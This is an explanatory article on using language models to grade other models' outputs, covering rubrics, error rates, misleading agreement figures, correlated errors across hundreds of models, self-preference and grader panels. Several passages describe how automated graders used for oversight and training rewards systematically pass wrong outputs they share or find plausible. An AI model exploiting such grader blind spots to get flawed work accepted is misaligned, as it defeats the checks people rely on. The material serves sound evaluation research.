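# Using a second language model to grade outputs: rubrics, source records and the errors a grader passes on

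## What a model grader does and how its errors are counted

A model grader is a large language model (LLM) that judges the output of another model, the generator. Its verdict can be a score, a preference between two outputs, or a pass or fail. Companies and researchers use graders because human reviewers are slow and expensive, and because most of what language models write (summaries, advice, reports, conversation) has no single correct version that a program could check for.

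The practice got its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to choose between chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

### From output to verdict

Suppose an online shop uses a generator to answer customers' questions about late parcels. A customer asks where her order is, and the generator writes that it left the depot on 3 March and should arrive within two days. Before the shop sends the reply, a program assembles a prompt for the grader. The prompt contains the customer's question, the reply and a rubric, which is the set of written criteria the grader must apply. In this case, every date in the reply must match the courier's log, and the reply must answer the question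 and promise no refund. The prompt may also include the log, which is the source record, the material the reply had to report accurately. If the log gives the departure date as 5 March, a grader that has the log can catch the mistake by comparing the two dates. The grader writes a short justification and a verdict for each criterion, the program combines the verdicts into one pass or fail, and the shop sends the reply or holds it back.

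Real systems follow much the same order. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 medical studies and describes a sequence in which researchers define the task and rubric, set up the grader, and then compare its verdicts with those of human experts. In some of the studies, the grader also received clinical guidelines, drug references or parts of a patient's record to check against. For an agent, a model that acts through software tools, the source record can be the log of its actions or the state of a database after it has finished.

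A source record differs from a reference answer, which someone has already accepted as correct and which the grader uses for comparison. Zheng and colleagues tested reference answers on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. That fell to 6 when the prompt told it to reason step by step, and to 3 when it was given a reference answer. The test is tiny and the model is old, but it is still instructive that GPT-4 misjudged an elementary problem after reading other models' wrong solutions, even though it could solve the problem when asked separately.

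### What the verdict is for

The most familiar use of a model grader is to produce a benchmark score. A tester gives a model hundreds of tasks, has a grader mark the answers and publishes the share that passed. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, describes this as an increasingly central way to compare models and advises testers to check any automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

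Developers also turn verdicts into a training reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) introduced one such method, in which a grader works through a checklist and the training algorithm uses the result to determine which responses to reinforce. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form of the reward as a weighted sum, Σ wₖ · sₖ, where sₖ is the grader's score on criterion k and wₖ is that criterion's weight. Developers can then train models on tasks with no exact answer, but doing so takes a great many calls to the grader. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for graders that need less compute. Rewards from a 1.7-billion-parameter grader raised their model's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. Rewards from an 8-billion-parameter grader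 raised it to 0.594, and the grading took more than ten times as long.

When a model grader supplies the reward, training reinforces any flaws the grader accepts. This also makes progress harder to measure. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run in which the number of responses with a perfect rubric score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, but the same kind of automated grading produced both the scores and the reward. A check with new responses and a different grader also suggested improvement but was inconclusive.

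A grader can also filter training data: a developer has a model write many examples and keeps the ones that the grader passes. Another use is checking a system before release. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends running automated tests before launch and again whenever an agent is changed or its model is upgraded, as the first line of defence against quality problems.

Anthropic advises grading with code where possible. Code can run a test suite, compare a string or check whether a refund exists in the database. It does this cheaply and consistently, but it is brittle. On CORE-Bench, a test for agents, the scoring code penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". This was one of several faults that held the model Opus 4.5 to 42%. After repairs, and with a less restrictive set-up around the model, it scored 95%. Human experts remain the standard for subjective or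 specialised work, but they are slow and expensive, so teams mostly use them to check the model grader on a sample.

### Verdict against truth

In that check, someone determines whether each output in the sample is good or bad and compares the answer with the grader's verdict. This produces four counts.

| | Output is good | Output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes it | correct pass | false pass (a miss) |
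| Grader fails it | false fail | correct fail |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the grader passes. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad outputs that it fails. Statisticians call these sensitivity and specificity. A grader that passes every output has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0.

The labels "positive" and "negative" cause some confusion because safety researchers often count a violation as the positive. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, does this, so its false negatives are false passes in the table above. Three of its graders (Grok, Gemini and Fanar) produced more false passes than false fails in every configuration. Fanar's ratio of false passes to false fails was about fourteen to one under one prompt, about twenty to one under another, and about five to one when the prompt included worked examples. Another grader produced more false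 fails than false passes. Because these ratios compare counts, they depend partly on how many violating and compliant responses the test contained, which is a reason to prefer TPR and TNR.

Error rates can differ widely depending on whether the table holds one entry per criterion or one per output. Suppose a rubric has five criteria, all of which an output must meet, and a grader has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.60 on each. If its errors on the five are independent, a good output passes all five checks with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.77, which is the TPR per output. An output that breaks exactly one criterion passes with probability 0.40 × 0.95⁴, or 0.33, so the TNR for this kind of bad output is 0.67. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that one mistake by a grader commonly affects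 several criteria of the same item.

Some prompts also let the grader answer that it cannot tell, which Anthropic recommends as a guard against invented verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch show that whoever counts the errors must then decide how to treat these answers. Leaving them out gives the grader's accuracy on only the items it judged. Counting them as fails erases the difference between "bad" and "unknown". Keeping them as a third category preserves that difference, but measures built for two categories then no longer apply without changes. They surveyed 24 papers and found that researchers rarely state which option they chose.

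### What a pass rate measures

Anyone who publishes the share of outputs that passed is publishing a mixture. Let p be the true share of good outputs. Of these the grader passes a fraction TPR. Of the bad outputs, whose share is 1 − p, it passes a fraction 1 − TNR. Adding the two gives

observed pass rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

In a hypothetical example, a generator writes 1,000 outputs, 800 of them good, and the grader has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.60.

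| | 800 good outputs | 200 bad outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 760 | 80 | 840 |
| Failed | 40 | 120 | 160 |

The grader passes 84% of the outputs, when 80% are actually good. This four-point error may matter little to someone who only wants a score. But someone who publishes or acts on the accepted outputs needs to know that 80 of those 840, or 9.5%, are bad, and that nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

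The direction of the error depends on p. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the observed pass rate is too high when p is below (1 − TNR) / [(1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR)] and too low when p is above it. For the invented grader, this threshold is 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89%. At exactly that point, the false passes and false fails cancel and the pass rate is correct, even though the grader still accepts 40% of bad outputs. An accurate pass rate is therefore not evidence that the individual verdicts are accurate. The paper also uses the formula in reverse to correct an observed pass rate.

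The distortion gets much larger when the generator is weak and the grader is lenient. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade the reasoning that a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote for the law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The grader saw the question and the reasoning with the final answer removed, and had to judge whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler set aside a third of the questions to measure the grader, and on those its TPR was 0.86 and its TNR 0.28. On the other two thirds, Gemma 3 12B got 33.4% of the answers right, but Mistral Large passed 72.3%. The formula predicts about 77%, though an exact match would be surprising because the rates came from different questions. Neither model is strong by 2026 standards, and not every grader is lenient. When Gemma 4 31B graded Gemma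 3 12B's reasoning on the engineering questions, its TNR was 0.89 and its TPR only 0.48, and its pass rate came out too low.

### Why high agreement can hide a low TNR

The most common way to argue that a grader is reliable is to report how often it agrees with people. In the invented example, it agrees with them on 760 + 120 of 1,000 outputs, or 88%, but misses two in every five bad outputs. Agreement equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR, so when most outputs are good, the TNR has little effect on it. A grader that passed every output unread would agree with people 80% of the time here. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, describes real graders with high overall accuracy that come close to passing everything.

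The 80% figure from 2023 doesn't show how well a model grades single outputs as pass or fail, because Zheng and colleagues measured preferences between two answers. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) notes that head-to-head comparisons produce balanced labels, so plain accuracy works well enough there. Pass-or-fail grading of mostly good outputs produces unbalanced labels. Giving the same verdict on every run doesn't make a grader accurate either, since a grader that passes everything is perfectly consistent. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a case of two small graders whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

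Researchers use several measures to get round the problem.

- Balanced accuracy is the mean of TPR and TNR. Passing everything scores 0.5.
- Macro F1 is the mean of two F1 scores, one for passes and one for fails. The F1 for passes is 2 × correct passes / (2 × correct passes + false passes + false fails), and the F1 for fails puts correct fails in place of correct passes.
- Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is what the grader and the human would reach if each kept their own share of passes but handed them out at random. Passing everything scores 0.

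After testing 21 graders, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) argue in *Reliability without Validity* that raw agreement overstates how well a grader tells good outputs from bad because it ignores chance. Kappa corrects for chance, but kappa and macro F1 also change with the share of good outputs, even if the grader stays the same. Every row below uses the same invented grader as before, with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.60.

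| Good outputs | Pass rate | Bad outputs among the passes | Agreement | Agreement if everything passes | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.5% | 29.6% | 77.5% | 50% | 0.775 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 84.0% | 9.5% | 88.0% | 80% | 0.775 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 95% | 92.3% | 2.2% | 93.3% | 95% | 0.775 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Agreement climbs down the column although the grader has not improved. In the last row, passing everything unread would beat it.

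Collot and colleagues argue for balanced accuracy on these grounds. They compare two graders on 1,000 items, 83 of which are violations. One grader missed 20 of the violations and the other missed 36. The grader that missed 36 scored higher on accuracy, F1 and macro F1 because it raised fewer false alarms, while the grader that missed 20 scored higher on balanced accuracy. In their simulations, selecting by balanced accuracy found the grader that best ranked a set of models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 70.7% for macro F1. This is an advantage for ranking models, which was their purpose. Whether a release check should weight false passes and false fails equally is a separate question that depends on how much harm a bad output would do.

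Balanced accuracy doesn't show which way a grader errs. If the invented grader's rates were swapped, so that its TPR was 0.60 and its TNR 0.95, its balanced accuracy would still be 0.775. But this stricter grader would pass 490 of the 1,000 outputs, and only 10 of those would be bad. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, used a grader that agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers, almost the same rate as the invented grader before the swap. False fails made up 10.8% of all cases and false passes 0.9%. From these figures, the TPR is 0.85 and the TNR 0.97. Two graders with the same agreement can thus err in opposite directions. Rao and Callison-Burch advise authors to print the four counts beside any single score.

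The TNR is usually estimated from the least data. A representative sample of 100 outputs from the invented example would contain about 20 bad ones, and a TNR of 0.60 measured on 20 outputs has a standard error of 11 percentage points. If 95% of the outputs were good, the sample would contain about five bad ones.

These rates can also differ from one generator to another. If they were the same, the observed difference in pass rates would equal the true difference times (TPR + TNR − 1), as Collot and colleagues show. For the invented grader that factor is 0.55, so a real improvement of ten points would appear as 5.5. When the rates differ, a grader can rank the generators in the wrong order, as happened with Fiedler's biology questions. Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% of them correctly and another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 71.8%, but Mistral Large passed 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6%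 of Qwen's. It passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma 4 31B, a grader from the same family as Gemma 3 12B, also ranked Qwen higher.

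## Over 350 models compared: graders that share the mistakes of the models they grade

On the biology questions, Mistral Large marked far more correct answers wrong for one model than for another. The rate of false passes can also vary between models, because a grader is likely to accept a mistake it would have made itself. How often that happens depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap across more than 350 models.

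### How often two models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues took two of their three datasets from public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on exam questions. Stanford's Helm leaderboard supplied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each, and Hugging Face's supplied the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate from 1 to 10 how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand for comparison.

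To compare two models' errors, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. They didn't count agreement across all questions because two accurate models agree on most of them simply by being right. For the résumés, they subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated these differences between models.

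On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm. Some of this agreement is easy to explain. For example, two Meta models, one built on a close relative of the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so on 99.87% of theirs, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

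Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because exam questions often contain one wrong option that is more tempting than the rest, and two models with little in common could both choose it. The measure doesn't separate this effect from a deeper similarity, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The distinction matters less to someone who relies on a grader, because the grader accepts the wrong answer either way.

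They then used regression to find which pairs agreed most. The last row below gives the sum of the regression coefficients for a pair in which both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average models from different companies | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
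| Both models more accurate | +0.050 | +0.136 | +0.086 |

The accuracy of two models has a considerable effect on how often they make the same errors. On Helm, the regression predicts that two strong models from different companies will give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both get wrong, and sharing a company adds only two percentage points. A developer who replaces a mediocre grader with an excellent one should expect fewer errors, but the errors that remain are more likely to match those of an excellent generator.

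### A grader that marks by its own answers

To see how this affects grading, Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company on Helm, or from each architecture on Hugging Face, as a grader. They marked every other model using the grader's answers as the answer key, then subtracted each model's true accuracy from the accuracy the grader had given it.

The graders tended to inflate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, and to understate the accuracy of stronger ones. Two kinds of question produce the difference. If both models choose the same wrong option, the generator gets a point it hasn't earned. If the generator is right and the grader is wrong, the generator loses a point it has earned. So

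judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions where both choose the same wrong option − share where only the generator is right

A weak generator is seldom right where a strong grader is wrong, so the grader rejects few of its correct answers. The generator also makes many errors, which gives the grader many chances to accept a wrong answer. When the generator is stronger than the grader, wrongly rejected answers outnumber wrongly accepted ones, because the grader cannot credit correct answers that are missing from its own key.

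Inflation of this kind is a sign of shared errors. If a generator with accuracy a and a grader with accuracy b made independent errors, spread evenly over three wrong options, the grader's estimate of the generator's accuracy minus its true accuracy would be (1 − b)(1 − 4a)/3. That is negative for every generator that does better than guessing, so the grader would score them all too low.

Suppose a generator and a grader each get 20% of a set of four-option questions wrong, and the grader passes an answer when it matches its own. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, both models choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 of the questions, or 1.3%. If the grader instead errs on half (an assumed figure) of the questions the generator gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, the Helm average, false passes rise to 0.2 ×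 0.5 × 0.6, or 6%.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passes | 640 | 700 |
| False fails | 160 | 100 |
| Correct fails | 187 | 140 |
| False passes | 13 | 60 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| TNR | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Agreement with the truth | 82.7% | 84.0% |

The grader has the same level of knowledge in both columns. When it shares the generator's errors, its false passes are four and a half times as common. Its overall agreement with the truth still rises slightly, because it also fails fewer good answers. Someone who checked only the agreement rate would therefore prefer the grader that shares the generator's errors.

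The assumption of one half looks reasonable when compared with the Helm data. In the example, there are 300 questions that at least one of the two models gets wrong, and on 60 of those (20%) both give the same wrong answer. In a second regression, Kim and colleagues estimate this share at about 24% for two average Helm models from different companies.

### Graders that read the answer

The graders in that experiment never read anything, whereas a grader in ordinary use sees the question and the whole reply, and could be influenced by how well the reply is argued. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested graders of this second kind in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They first defined a measure of how alike two models are, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but calculates the two kinds of agreement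 in it differently.

The observed agreement in the formula is an average over all questions, where the value for each question is the sum, over its options, of the product of the two models' probabilities for that option. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models put on the correct option, and every question has k options, it equals p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1). A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracies imply. In the example above, with each answer treated as certain, chance agreement is 0.653 in both columns. Observed agreement is also 0.653 when errors are independent, so CAPA is 0. When errors are shared, observed agreement is 0.76 and CAPA is 0.31. Unlike the measure used by Kim and colleagues, CAPA also reflects how often both models get the same question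 wrong.

Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro that still make sense without their answer options. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and the similarities between models. Nine graders, all open models from 2024, then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer.

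All nine graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation is justified, because a weak model differs from a capable grader and also deserves a low score. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every grader. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple choice (51% against 41%).

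Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, give a reason not to attribute everything to shared errors. They had 11 graders mark the answers of three generally weaker models on 21 tasks and answer the same questions themselves. If a grader judged only from its own answer, it should judge well where it knows the answer and badly where it doesn't. At first sight, the results fit this. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 for passes of 0.91 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.35 on the others.

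But that F1 depends on how many of the answers are correct, and the questions a strong grader gets wrong are usually ones that weaker generators get wrong too. When Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the answer under review was correct, they found only a weak link between a grader knowing the right answer and judging the answer under review correctly. The graders did well on correct answers and worse on incorrect ones, and they passed too many overall, by an average of 11 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 22 for Mistral Large 2.

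A grader can therefore pass a wrong answer to a question it would have answered correctly, which the answer-key model rules out. GPT-4 did this in 2023 on the elementary mathematics problem it misjudged. False passes come from shared errors and also from leniency towards plausible replies, which is perhaps the larger source for these graders. Lin and colleagues gave each grader its own answer as a reference, which raised the correlation between answering and judging by 0.35 on average. This makes better use of what the grader knows, but it also brings the grader closer to the answer key in the worked example, so the grader's own mistakes turn into false passes.

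### Shared errors and self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to give its own outputs more credit than they deserve. Shared errors can raise scores without it. The grader in the worked example has no information about which model wrote an answer, and it would accept the same wrong option from any model. Self-preference and shared errors are hard to separate in practice because both raise the scores of models related to the grader.

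A simple comparison of scores doesn't even establish that there is a bias, since a good model's answers may deserve to win. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures self-preference as the difference between a grader's scores for its own answers and a trusted set of judgements of the same answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) deals with graders that compare their own answer with another model's, and splits the bias in two:

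bias = (1 − Acc) × U − Acc × (1 − R)

Acc is the share of comparisons that the grader's own answer should win. U is how often the grader picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and R is how often it does so when its answer is better. A grader that overrates its bad answers and underrates its good ones can have a total bias of zero, so the paper treats U as the harmful part.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found, on a measure much like U, that stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to choose their own answer when it was wrong and the alternative was right. Stronger models are wrong less often, so this applies to fewer cases. It needn't involve favouritism, because a model that has got a question wrong may well make the same mistake when it grades the answer. That would be the extreme case of shared errors, because the same model writes and grades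 the answer.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how each grader ranked its own medical answer with how outside graders ranked it. Every grader ranked its own answer higher than the outside graders did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. Graders also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own, which suggests that the bias comes more from preferring a certain kind of answer than from recognising a particular author. Similar beliefs about medicine could produce that preference.

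The best evidence on the other side comes from *MA-Bench*, a benchmark for military planning (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 graded the same 216 planning briefs against pass-or-fail requirements written by experts. For each pair of graders, the researchers measured how much higher one grader scored its own model family than the other grader did, then subtracted the same gap for all other families. The results ran from −0.029 to +0.005, on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. None of the three graders showed a meaningful preference for its own family, and the larger differences were negative, which suggests slight harshness.

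The requirements may explain the contrast with the medical study. Judging whether a brief mentions a particular tension between two tasks depends less on the grader's opinion than judging which of several medical answers is best. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' result is good evidence against self-preference in current models under strict criteria. But because they compared the three graders with one another, it can't show whether all three make the same errors.

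### Adding more graders

If one grader shares the generator's mistakes, an obvious remedy is to ask several graders and take a majority vote. How much this helps depends on the correlation between the graders' errors, usually written ρ. Suppose n graders have the same error rate and every pair has the same ρ. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single grader, where independent graders would give 1/n. The panel therefore carries as much information as this number of independent graders:

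effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated ρ for juries made up of one model sampled several times. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading comparisons, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax models. Five graders at ρ = 0.95 are equivalent to 5/4.8, or about 1.04, independent graders. At ρ = 0.70 they are equivalent to about 1.3, and more samples cannot raise the total above 1/ρ.

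Extra votes barely helped Qwen3-1.7B, which chose correctly 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is a poor illustration of the effect of correlation, since a model that does worse than a coin toss wouldn't gain from independent votes either. Predictions of accuracy for juries in general are more convincing evidence. Those that assumed independence missed by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on a second dataset. When Yang and colleagues allowed for the correlation, ρ, these medians fell to 0.8 and 0.4 points.

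In that study, asking the same model five times fell short of what independence predicts, and so did juries that mixed model families. Three other studies from 2026 measured the shortfall. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 grader configurations to check product data for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested small open models and several of the strongest commercial ones on choices between two answers.

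| Panel | Graders | Average ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: several families and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six commercial and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

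Agreement among all the graders on a panel is weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent graders would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of the items are debatable even for people, but the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed. The panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best member did better than the panel. But the *SynthAVE* panel did better than every one of its members, so voting can help even when the effective number is low.

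The effective number measures how much independent information a panel holds, but Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict accuracy. On the 400 comparisons where they tested all their panels, the mixed panel of 11 had the most independent information and was right 91.5% of the time, while the three commercial models had barely a third as much and were right 93.3% of the time. On a second dataset, where the commercial models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better.

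Kim and colleagues found a similar tension in a simulation of hiring. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none, though some of them may have suited none of the jobs. When the firms competed to fill their vacancies, they hired the best-suited people when they used the latest models, which were individually accurate but more correlated with one another than randomly selected models.

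A majority vote removes errors that only a few graders make, but not those that most of them share. A generator trained in much the same way is likely to make these shared errors too. Letting a minority of graders veto a pass would catch more of them, but would also fail more correct outputs.

### What a different model family buys

Using a grader from another family prevents a model from grading its own output, which would combine identical knowledge gaps with any self-preference. The further benefit varies between studies. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped much more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found only a small difference, 0.44 against 0.39, and his three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found no benefit among the strongest models they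 tested, where the average correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

In the regression for Helm, two average models from the same company choose the same wrong option on 62% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 60% for two from different companies. In the worked example, with the overlap held at one half, switching to a grader from another company would cut false passes from 6.2% to 6.0% of the questions.

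A difference in capability lowers the correlation far more. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between a commercial model and a small open one. But the small models were right on 66% of the comparisons, against about 90% for the commercial ones, so much of that independence comes from mistakes a stronger grader wouldn't make.

A grader with a different design may still make the same mistakes as LLM graders. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. It compared them with three inexpensive LLM graders on 5,003 verdicts that had human labels. Where Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM graders gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the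 Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The Decider is itself a fine-tuned language model, so its design is closer to the LLM graders' than the term "decision model" suggests. Some of the shared errors may also come from the labels, because human raters can follow conventions that the rubric doesn't state, and every grader will then miss them.

Rao and Callison-Burch also worked out what would happen if a decision model settled the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to an LLM. This combination can beat the LLM alone only if the decision model is right on some cases that the LLM gets wrong. Even with the best possible cut-off for confidence, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single grader. It saved money, though, because the LLM graders cost at least 16 times as much to run.

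Using a grader from a different model family also doesn't supply evidence missing from the prompt, so a grader from any company will miss a wrong date if it never receives the courier's log. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a grader's error rates separately for each generator, against known correct answers. For false passes, this means collecting outputs that the generator got wrong and counting how many the grader accepts. A TNR measured on another model's mistakes can be too high, because the grader may not share those mistakes.

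## Research reports and rule sets: narrow criteria, judged one at a time

A grader judging whether a long answer is good must rely on its own view of the subject, which the generator may share. A rubric can break the decision into smaller questions that depend less on opinion. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, did this for deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write a long report on what they find.

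### How 26 criteria score one report

ResearchRubrics has 101 research questions, on subjects from machine learning to history and consumer purchases, and 2,593 criteria, or about 26 per question. Three people worked on each question. One wrote the question and its criteria, a colleague reviewed them until the two agreed, and a third made a final independent check. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, meaning people with a strong technical background and skill in designing tasks. These experts chose subjects they knew but were not specialists in each question's field. No language model wrote or suggested any of the criteria.

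Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5. Weights of 4 and 5 mark what a report must contain, smaller positive weights mark what would improve it, and negative weights belong to criteria that describe an error. The grader receives the question, the report and one criterion, and answers "satisfied" (1), "partially satisfied" (0.5) or "not satisfied" (0). With wᵢ for the weight of criterion i and mᵢ for the grader's verdict on it,

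score = Σ wᵢ · mᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a short rubric has three positive criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an error criterion with a weight of −4. A report satisfies the first criterion, partially satisfies the second, misses the third and makes the error. Its score is (5 + 1.5 + 0 − 4)/10, or 0.25. Without the error it would score 0.65. On the real benchmark, the best of three commercial agents, Google's, averaged 0.677. In close to half of all failures, an agent missed a requirement that the question left unstated or failed to combine information from several sources.

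A weighted sum lets strengths make up for faults. If the positive weights add up to 80, a report can miss a mandatory criterion worth 5 and still score 94%. This does little harm in a ranking of agents, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to publish a report. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, fails the whole task if one must-have criterion is not met.

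To check the graders, nine human annotators judged 303 reports, three for each question. Sharma and colleagues compared the annotators' verdicts with those of three models, once using all three verdict categories and once counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". The ranges below cover the three agents whose reports were graded.

| Grader | Macro F1, two verdicts | Macro F1, three verdicts |
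|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.717–0.732 | 0.538–0.553 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.718–0.742 | 0.527–0.532 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.721–0.760 | 0.557–0.567 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the grading more discriminating. But part of the drop in macro F1 occurs because adding a third verdict lowers the score expected from guessing. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score 0.50 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, the results would still drop, but by less, from about 0.43–0.52 with two verdicts to 0.29–0.35 with three.

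Even with two verdicts, the graders fell 12 to 17 percentage points short of the best agreement between people, which would put that agreement at about 0.88. These models are a year old, and newer ones may do better. Like balanced accuracy, macro F1 doesn't show whether the graders were too lenient or too strict.

### What makes a criterion narrow

Suppose an agent has to summarise a city council's report on a bus trial. According to the report, which is invented for this example, the trial covered routes 4 and 9, the average wait fell from 12 minutes to 9, passenger numbers did not change, and the trial cost £240,000. The agent writes:

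> The trial on routes 4 and 9 worked well. The average wait fell from 12 minutes to 9, a cut of a third, and the council spent £240,000.

A grader with the single criterion "is accurate and complete" could easily pass this summary, because it reads well and most of its figures match the report. Grading it against five narrower criteria gives a different result.

| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The summary names routes 4 and 9 as the routes in the trial. | pass |
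| The summary gives the average wait as 12 minutes before the trial and 9 minutes during it. | pass |
| If the summary expresses the fall in waiting time as a share, that share is 25%, or a quarter. | fail |
| The summary states that passenger numbers did not change. | fail |
| The summary gives the cost of the trial as £240,000. | pass |

If all five are mandatory, the summary fails, and the developer also learns what to correct.

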